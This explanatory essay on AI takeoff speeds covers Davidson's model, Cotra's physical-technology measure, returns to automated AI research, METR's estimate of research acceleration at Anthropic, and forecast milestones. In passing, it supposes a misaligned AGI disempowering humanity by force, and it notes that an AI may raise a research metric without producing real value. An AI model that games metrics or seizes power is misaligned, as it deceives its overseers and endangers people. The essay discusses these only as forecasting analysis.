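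His best guess is that training AGI would take $10^{36}$ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that training AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks would take $10^{32}$. The gap is therefore 10,000-fold, though he considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence for these figures is weak:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold.
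- People with brains 10 per cent larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average. Extrapolated "heroically", a tenfold larger brain would add 120 points, which suggests a gap of only 10- to 100-fold. But this treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI can be far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others.
- Automating part of a job is often awkward because its tasks depend on one another. AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the work might then be nearly good enough to do all of it, which would narrow the gap.

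The speed depends on three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{computing per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}.$$

Effective compute is the product of several factors, so their continuous growth rates add. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that spending then rises much faster. At first, effective compute grows by about 0.7 powers of ten a year, partly because developers devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to their largest training runs. When that share can't rise further, growth slows to about 0.4 powers of ten a year. At an average of 0.5, effective compute takes eight years to grow by four powers of ten. Further bottlenecks in research and investment lengthen this to twelve years.

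Partial automation shortens it again. If AI takes over a fraction $x$ of tasks and people move to the rest, each remaining task gets $1/(1-x)$ times as many workers. Output therefore rises by at least that factor, as long as AI keeps pace on its own tasks. With unlimited AI labour the increase could reach

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1-1/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ describes how tightly the unautomated tasks limit everything else. A more negative $\rho$ means a tighter bottleneck. Davidson's guess of $-0.5$ makes the exponent 3, so automating half of all tasks raises output between twofold and eightfold. The same reasoning applies to research, where automation speeds up the progress that leads to more automation.

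A simplified version shows how feedback affects timing. Let $u$ be the fraction of tasks still left to people, and suppose that without feedback it falls by one unit per unit of time. Going from 0.8 to 0 then takes 0.8 units. If feedback raises the speed to $1/u$, it takes $0.8^2/2 = 0.32$ units, which is 2.5 times faster. Davidson found about the same ratio in his full simulations, where automation reduces the twelve years to five.

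| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human effort only, with further bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Partial automation added | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

The last median is lower partly because easily trained AGI rules out a very large gap, which reduces the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. Some simulations also assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so progress is already accelerating when AI can do 20 per cent of ordinary tasks.

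The middle 80 per cent of the simulations gave takeoffs of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own forecast in 2023 also had a median of three years, but he widened the range because the model leaves out sudden jumps in capability, delays in deployment, and the work of gathering data. He gave a 10 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10 per cent chance of one longer than twenty years.

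AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level in chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason to expect a slower takeoff. Davidson answers that investment in those games grew more slowly, that AI wasn't speeding up the research, and that the range of skill among people paid to play is much narrower than among all players. The first two answers are reasonable, but they depend on the model's assumptions about how fast spending grows and how much AI speeds up research. The third would support a short takeoff only if the range of skill in paid work generally is similarly narrow.

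### Evidence and revisions since 2023

For his model, Davidson guessed that investors would start spending heavily on AI in about 2034, a date Astral Codex Ten called "way too conservative" in 2023. Earlier investment makes AGI arrive sooner, but it doesn't necessarily shorten takeoff. If developers are already using a large share of the world's chips for their biggest training runs when AI can do 20 per cent of tasks, they have less room to scale up quickly afterwards.

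*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the share of work AI can do. Experienced workers rated the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' work was at least minimally acceptable without edits about 60 per cent of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70 per cent of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

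That does not mean AI could readily automate 70 per cent of cognitive work. The sample included only tasks for which GPT-4 had predicted that a language model would save time, and the results are not weighted by pay. An employer may also have to check every output to find the 30 per cent that are unacceptable, and the study didn't test whether employers could profitably reorganise the work within a year. The results therefore don't show whether AI has passed Davidson's 20 per cent threshold.

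It is more informative about the shape of progress. Success rates are only about seven percentage points lower for tasks that take ten times as long, and newer models have improved at short and long tasks alike. These results fit Davidson's assumption of continuous progress better than the idea that whole groups of tasks suddenly become possible. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, depending on task length. Since they find that failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, the longest tasks would reach any given success rate roughly five years after the shortest. This gap is close to Davidson's estimates. However, length is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI, and the projection includes no feedback from automated research.

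Later models have kept the gap but changed its size. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that 52 per cent of the remaining distance to full automation, counted in powers of ten, lies beyond the 20 per cent point. If eleven powers of ten remain, as in one of its examples, the gap is about 500,000-fold, fifty times Davidson's best guess. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates a takeoff of 1.5 years, measured from the full automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. This estimate isn't directly comparable with Davidson's three years because the start and end points are both different.

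### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's main definition concerns capability, but *Takeoff speeds report* also defines an impact takeoff, the transition from AI with a significant effect on the world to AI with a transformative one. An economic impact is significant when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output. An impact is transformative when AI causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example by raising economic growth from today's rate of around 3 per cent a year to about 30 per cent.

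Suppose that a given level of capability leads, after some delay, to a given level of impact. If the delay is $d_0$ years at the start of takeoff and $d_1$ years at the end, then

$$\text{length of impact takeoff} = \text{length of capability takeoff} + d_1 - d_0.$$

A constant delay makes the impact takeoff later but no slower. The two differ in length only if the delay changes.

Impact takeoff is slower than capability takeoff when later systems take longer than earlier ones to have their effect. AI might go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent in one year, while regulation and safety concerns keep the most advanced systems out of most workplaces. If the early systems take five years to have their effect and the later ones take forty, the one-year capability takeoff leads to a 36-year impact takeoff, from year 5 to year 41.

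Impact takeoff is faster than capability takeoff when more advanced systems are easier to deploy. Employers might need twelve years to reorganise their work around the early systems, but only three to adopt later AI that can adapt to existing jobs. If capability takeoff took ten years, impact takeoff would then take only one. In a more extreme case from Davidson, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI disempowers humanity by force.

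Davidson expects impact takeoff to be the slower of the two, unless most of the impact comes suddenly after AI surpasses people. He thinks it is probably more important but harder to forecast, because it depends on regulation, equipment and the work of putting AI to use. Impact could also come too late to serve as a warning, since he considers it plausible that AI able to kill everyone will exist before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to output.

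### Cotra's measure of physical technology

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a measure of impact that doesn't depend on sales or prices. It starts from the average pace of progress over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields will make in each calendar year after that.

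She distinguishes three views:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI improves its own software until, within months, it is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology changes little during those months, but then advances by centuries in months, weeks or even days.
- **Slow takeoff.** AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only by also automating the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. The world becomes unrecognisable within years, and physical signs appear before AI can do all the research.
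- **No takeoff.** Automated research makes progress modestly faster, or merely prevents it from slowing down.

The measure shows disagreement about takeoff speed even among people who forecast similar dates for AGI. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI soon but think takeoff will be very slow.

The measure also shows how much more a lead is worth when progress is fast. If the leader's laboratories make 400 years of progress a year, a six-month lead amounts to 200 years of technology, which would very likely give the leader a decisive strategic advantage in weapons.

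Cotra doesn't specify how to calculate the number, but AI Impacts' method of converting an advance into years of earlier progress would work for a technology with a steady exponential trend. If the energy a battery stores per dollar had been doubling every eight years and then quadrupled in one year, that year's advance would equal 16 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Combining the fields into one number is harder, and the result depends on the choice of average. If one field makes 30 years of progress in a year and another makes one, the arithmetic mean is 15.5 years and the geometric mean is about 5.5. Some technologies will run into physical limits, however good the research is, and others will have no earlier trend to compare against. Nobody knows how long human engineers would have taken to invent molecular nanotechnology, for example, so the number for a very fast takeoff would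 be largely a guess.

A more serious weakness is that physical technology, like output, would be a late signal of a fast takeoff. In a footnote to her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities could rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She prefers the physical graph because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. That is a good reason to use it to describe takeoff's effects, but not to rely on it as a warning.

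### Tasks that the law reserves for people

Suppose AI could cheaply do all cognitive work, but the law reserves a tenth of it, measured by pay, for people. For example, the law might require a human judge to decide each case and a human doctor to sign each prescription.

Davidson's wording leaves it unclear whether AI could readily automate the reserved tasks. No further engineering or change of workflow is necessary, which suggests that it could and that takeoff is therefore over. But an organisation can't lawfully profit from using AI for these tasks, which suggests that AI couldn't readily automate them and that takeoff can't finish until the law changes. The first reading fits Davidson's purpose better, because he treats regulation as separating impact from capability.

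How much reserving jobs for people limits AI's impact depends on whether displaced workers can move into those jobs. If they all could, the formula for partial automation gives at least ten times the output. Spread over eight years, a tenfold increase is growth of 33 per cent a year, enough for a transformative impact. But displaced translators can't quickly become judges. If the number of judges stayed fixed and every other activity needed a fixed amount of their time per unit of output, output wouldn't rise at all.

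The effect on Cotra's measure depends on which tasks the law reserves for humans. A law requiring judges to be human would have little direct effect on battery progress. But if human inspectors had to approve every experiment, chemical plant and rocket launch, physical technology could advance much more slowly, even if the inspectors earned a tiny share of the world's pay.

### The last 1 per cent of tasks

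If AI could do 20 per cent of tasks in 2027, 99 per cent in 2030 and the last 1 per cent only in 2045, takeoff by Davidson's definition would last 18 years. With a finishing level of 99 per cent, it would last three. Few other choices in the definition can change the length of takeoff so much, and there is least evidence about the hardest tasks.

The models and the data imply very different timescales for such tasks. In the simplified feedback model, progress is fastest at the end, and the last 1 per cent takes 1/6,400 of the takeoff, or about seven hours of a five-year one. On the trend that Mertens and colleagues found, a failure rate would take eleven to fourteen years to fall from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. A 1 per cent failure rate isn't the same as 1 per cent of tasks remaining, and automated research could speed up the trend. Still, seven hours is hard to believe if the last tasks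 are difficult for reasons that more research labour doesn't quickly remove. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure this gap include having AIs manage a real café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

The last tasks need not hold up the economy, even if they take years to automate. With 99 per cent of tasks automated, Davidson's formula gives an increase in output of between a hundredfold and a millionfold. The lower figure comes entirely from moving everyone into the remaining work. If nobody moved, output would not rise in the lower case, but it would still rise 10,000-fold in the upper case, where $\rho = -0.5$ lets abundant AI labour partly make up for scarce human labour. None of these increases could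 happen immediately, because they would require more buildings and machines, which the formula leaves out. Davidson's "wild guess" is that without more of them, even unlimited AGI would raise output only about sixfold, so physical capital might become the constraint well before the last 1 per cent of tasks.

Research can also be held up because a task's share of pay may be very different from its share of elapsed time. Suppose that developing a new alloy takes 100 days, and that one step accounts for 1 per cent of the pay but 40 of the days, because samples have to age in a furnace. If AI does everything else instantly, it has automated 99 per cent of the work as measured by pay, but the project still takes 40 days, so on Cotra's measure the field makes only 2.5 years of progress a year. Automating the remaining step as well would not shorten the project if the samples still had to age.

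Cotra's thought experiment begins when AI can do all the intellectual work in research, so its starting point also depends on when AI can do the last 1 per cent. But she measures takeoff by the pace of technology, which people can calculate in any year, even before AI can do all of that work. If AI did 99 per cent of research and technology was advancing by fifty years every year, Cotra's measure would show that an extremely fast takeoff was already under way, but nobody could yet say how long takeoff would last by Davidson's definition.

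## Takeoff defined by the pace of AI research

AI research has very little weight in Davidson's task-share measure, because few people do it for a living. Many recent forecasters nevertheless date the start of takeoff to when AI automates this research, since that could speed up the automation of everything else.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes how automated research could produce more numerous and more efficient AI systems, which could then do still more research. The paper says this could plausibly start a "runaway positive feedback loop", but it distinguishes such a loop from a discontinuity. Its safety plan assumes that general capability won't jump while computing power and research effort rise gradually, but sets no limit on progress per calendar year. If AI systems did a year's worth of research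 in a week, capability could improve by a year's worth in that week without violating the assumption. Developers could still test each system before building the next, but they would have very little time for each test, and AI might have to take over more of the safety work.

### From automated coding to top experts

Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 per cent. Cotra calls the figure arbitrary and has named three other points on the same scale. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up progress, as it now would in a chess team of a person and a computer. The 25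 per cent threshold is somewhat beyond parity.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a sequence of three milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
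| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

Cotra's test and the Superhuman AI Researcher are easily confused milestones, and a company could reach either one first. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 40 with AI alone, and 10 with the world's best researchers and no AI. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher, since 40 is more than 10, but it fails Cotra's test by a wide margin, because dismissing the staff would cut progress by 60 per cent. Now suppose that slow experiments limit progress whoever does the research, so the company makes 100 units with people and AI together, 80 with AI alone, and 90 with the best researchers and no AI. It passes Cotra's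 test, because dismissing the staff would cut progress by only 20 per cent, but it doesn't yet have a Superhuman AI Researcher, since 80 is less than 90. A forecast for "automated AI research" could refer to either milestone.

### The condition for acceleration

Good's 1965 argument included no estimate of how much each improvement speeds up the next. Economists who study AI research now try to estimate this with $r$, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

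Assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Let $S$ be the quality of the software and $E$ the total effort so far, both starting at 1. Then $S = E^r$, and effort accumulates at the rate $dE/dt = kS$. The growth rate of quality is

$$g_S = r\,\frac{dE/dt}{E} = rk\,E^{\,r-1}.$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, growth speeds up as effort accumulates. If $r$ equals 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is less than 1, quality keeps improving but more and more slowly. The table shows all three cases, assuming the first doubling of quality takes a year.

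| Doubling of quality | $r = 2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

When $r$ is 0.5, each doubling of quality requires four times as much cumulative effort as the one before. The better software supplies effort only twice as fast, so the next doubling takes twice as long. When $r$ is 2, each doubling requires only 1.41 times as much effort, and the software again supplies it twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 29 per cent less time. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than three and a half years. In practice, $r$ would eventually fall, because researchers find the easiest improvements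 first. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from training data, so they can't make that gain again.

The calculation treats labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. Doubling software quality on a fixed stock of chips then raises effort by only 41 per cent, and growth speeds up only if $r$ is greater than 2. At $r = 1.5$, software progress becomes explosive if only labour matters, because each doubling takes 21 per cent less time than the last. If experiments matter equally, progress slows, and each doubling takes 12 per cent longer than the last.

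The limit could be even stricter. If every promising idea needs a month-long test and the company has enough chips for only ten tests at a time, extra AI researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. The company can buy more chips, although this growth comes from outside the feedback loop, or its AI researchers can get better at choosing which ideas to test.

### Efficiency and capability

A single measure of software quality also doesn't distinguish between doing the same research with fewer resources and being able to do more difficult research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is implausible, and for the same reason, a huge number of copies of a weak AI may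 not replace one good researcher.

Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. In this model, the chips run AI researchers that are already trained. The tasks are complements, so neglecting some of them holds back the rest.

Both kinds of progress are necessary. If AI can do half the tasks, then with Tadepalli's figure for how tightly tasks depend on one another, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. At 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if the chips can supply only as much labour as the human staff, research output can at most double, even if AI can do nearly everything.

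Tadepalli asks when progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Let a 1 per cent advance in AI technology raise efficiency by $\eta$ per cent and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$ per cent. An explosion then requires

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1.$$

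As in Trammell and Korinek's model, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The new term $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task substitutes for another. The first ratio is the return to efficiency, and the second is the return to capability. Each has the same role as $r$ in the simpler calculation, and the lower of the two determines the long-run outcome.

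For efficiency, Tadepalli used published estimates of how fast algorithms improve on fixed tasks. For capability, he used the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, together with data on how long research tasks take people.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates pass the test, though the estimate for efficiency only just does. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.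 The model leaves out computing power for training and experiments, and a shortage of either could stop the loop even if both conditions hold.

A takeoff can pass the test without being hard. In the simple calculation above, a return of 1.07 shortens each doubling by only about 4 per cent. If the first doubling took a year, doublings would take about eleven years to speed up to one every six months. With the same starting point, a return of 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's interval, would produce infinitely many doublings in less than three years. Both cases count as intelligence explosions, but the slower one would leave a lot of time to respond.

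The model is also a reason to doubt that takeoff should be dated only from full automation. In it, an explosion can occur even though AI never automates every research task, provided the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. The acceleration might be well advanced by the time a company could safely do without human researchers.

### METR's measurements of research and task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied the pace of research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice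 the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a year, its models made progress that would have taken roughly two years at the old pace. By AI Impacts' method, that puts them about one year ahead of trend, far short of the ten years that count as a substantial discontinuity.

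Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with the model Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading, so outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration.

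METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that more computing power for experiments, rather than for training, is a likely cause. If so, some of the acceleration came from buying chips, and better AI researchers would not be enough to sustain it. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

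Twice the progress requires much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra is a colleague of METR's investigators but did not work on their report.)

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If software used to provide half the growth, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total by itself. If it provided two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.
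2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the increase, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it may now be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits this estimate, although people are not very reliable judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such figures precisely. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that a company would be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. Making employees four times as fast is better than having four times as many, since some research steps must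 be done in sequence.

Counts of computer code measure coding output, which is only one part of research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) calculates from this increase that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as fast, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation. A company could therefore truthfully report a twofold, eightfold or tenfold acceleration within the same year, depending on what it measures.

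METR also measures what models can do, including their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli reports that the time horizons of leading models on METR's software and research tasks have doubled every four to seven months. However, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

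At that rate, time horizons grow roughly three- to eightfold a year. They measure what AI can do, and the trend would look the same whether it came from AI doing AI research, human ingenuity or more chips. A constant doubling time, however short, is also exponential growth, so it does not by itself show that a feedback loop is speeding up. The measure also has no obvious endpoint. Lifland and colleagues stopped using it as their only guide to the Automated Coder because it is unclear which time horizon that milestone requires, or whether any finite one would be enough.

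Tadepalli's estimate of the return to capability already reflects these doubling times. A faster trend would raise the estimate but might not make an explosion much more likely, because efficiency is probably the constraint, and time horizons are weak evidence of how cheaply AI can do the work.

### Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in effect since July 2026 sets two conditions:

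- The company observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly the automation of research by AI, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This can serve as a working definition of fast takeoff. It specifies a quantity, a level and a cause, and a company can apply it while takeoff is happening, which isn't possible with a limit on elapsed time.

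Even so, people with access to the same figures have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In August the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, though METR agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. In the same week as the review, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra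 thinks it already has.

The wording leaves room for disagreement even when the measurements are exact. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. That falls short if AI has to supply the whole doubling, but it may be enough if total progress has to double and AI only has to be the main cause. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If Anthropic's models improved faster than that average during some earlier period, comparing recent progress with that period would give a lower ratio.

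The threshold also doesn't specify a level at which takeoff ends. If two companies cross it on the same day, one might stay at twice the old pace and make four years' worth of progress in the next two years. The other's pace might double again every six months, giving it fifteen years' worth in the same period. Only the second is on a course that resembles a hard takeoff. The threshold therefore works better as an early warning than as a measure of how abrupt the takeoff will be.

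### Research judgement and the date of the last milestone

METR's assessment quickly changed some prominent forecasts. In August, Lifland and colleagues had estimated the date of the Automated Coder from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which Anthropic's employee surveys can support, it would arrive around November 2027.

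In August, the three forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. In November, they and their colleagues all thought that even the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They infer from it that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that level by November 2026.

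They also tried several ways of extrapolating to the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

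These dates are fairly close, but the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it might seem. The full model predicted later dates when the forecasters also required it to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

The pace of AI research depends heavily on "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026) models it as two skills. The first, "transfer", is the share of the gain from small experiments that survives when researchers run their best idea at full scale. The second, "validity", is how far an improvement on the chosen metric leads to something of real value, such as a better AI model or a new insight.

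AI can practise predicting which results will transfer to full scale, because a full-scale run shows whether the prediction was right. Learning to judge validity, or whether a metric reflects real value, is harder. Real value is difficult to measure, an AI may find ways to raise the metric without producing any, and it may take use in the world to show whether the metric was valid.

In the baseline, AI's judgement about transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, while its judgement about validity improves by only 0.5. To move from the level of an average researcher to two standard deviations above it, AI would need eight months of progress at that pace on transfer but four years on validity. The model puts TED-AI, the last milestone, in February 2029. If judgement about validity improves as fast as judgement about transfer, the date is June 2027,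 which is twenty months earlier and close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

METR's figures can't show which rate is right because they mostly cover well-specified tasks, where AI can easily check its success. For transfer, both versions of the model would predict fast progress on such tasks. Evidence about validity would have to come from research whose value becomes clear only later, so much of it would arrive too late for a forecaster who needs an answer in 2027.

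Tadepalli objects more generally that evidence about automating AI research does not bear on the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think this step requires data from fields outside AI research. ronbodkin cites the view that, in most fields other than coding, this data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If that is right, a company could automate all its research and still have to wait for its systems to spread widely through places like hospitals, factories and courts before the capability takeoff could finish.

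## The coordination level at which AI firms can grow without limit

A company that gave every task to AI would still have to get its AI systems to work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that this coordination could matter more for the economy than skill at any task. In the paper's model, AI could surpass every human expert and still work best in firms of about seven copies. But if the copies coordinate well enough, a firm becomes more productive the larger it gets, and one firm can supply an entire market. The level of coordination at which this becomes possible could serve as a threshold for an impact takeoff.

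### Coase's question

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy and sell each piece of work on the open market. He answered that using the market has costs. An employer who had to find and bargain with new staff every morning would get little done. One giant firm doesn't employ everyone because organising work inside a firm has costs too, and they rise as the firm grows. A firm stops growing when doing one more job itself would cost more than paying an outsider to do it.

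Large organisations are hard to run because people have limited attention and memory. People also can't put everything they know into words, so some of it is lost whenever they hand work to a colleague. They also have their own careers and aims, which may conflict with the firm's goals. Imas and colleagues give the example of a team that writes and documents a piece of software. Two people sitting side by side can keep the whole design in mind, but twenty people in several subteams spend more of their time in meetings, and each subteam starts to pursue its own goals.

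Copies of an AI model might avoid much of this. They have the same parameters, they can pass one another a complete record of their work, and their owner can give them all the same objective. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a hypothetical Google in which copies of the chief executive replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The essay predicts that firms will grow much larger as a result, though it puts the chance that it is roughly right at only 25 per cent. But identical copies have the same blind spots, so they may be bad at catching one another's mistakes.

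Hanson objected that a single dominant AI would have enormous internal coordination problems. Imas and colleagues represent the severity of such problems as a number that researchers could in principle measure.

### Competence, coordination and the best size for a firm

Their main example is an economy of fourteen people with two productive skills, coding and writing.

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination | Competence alone |
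|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

Competence is skill at productive tasks. A firm's competence $L$ is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill $\bar{y}_1$ and average writing skill $\bar{y}_2$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}.$$

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance. The ordinary average of a coder's two skills is 5, but a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8 because poor writing limits the finished product.

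Coordination is the ability to work with others. In a firm with $m$ workers and average coordination $c$, output per worker is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c} \times \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

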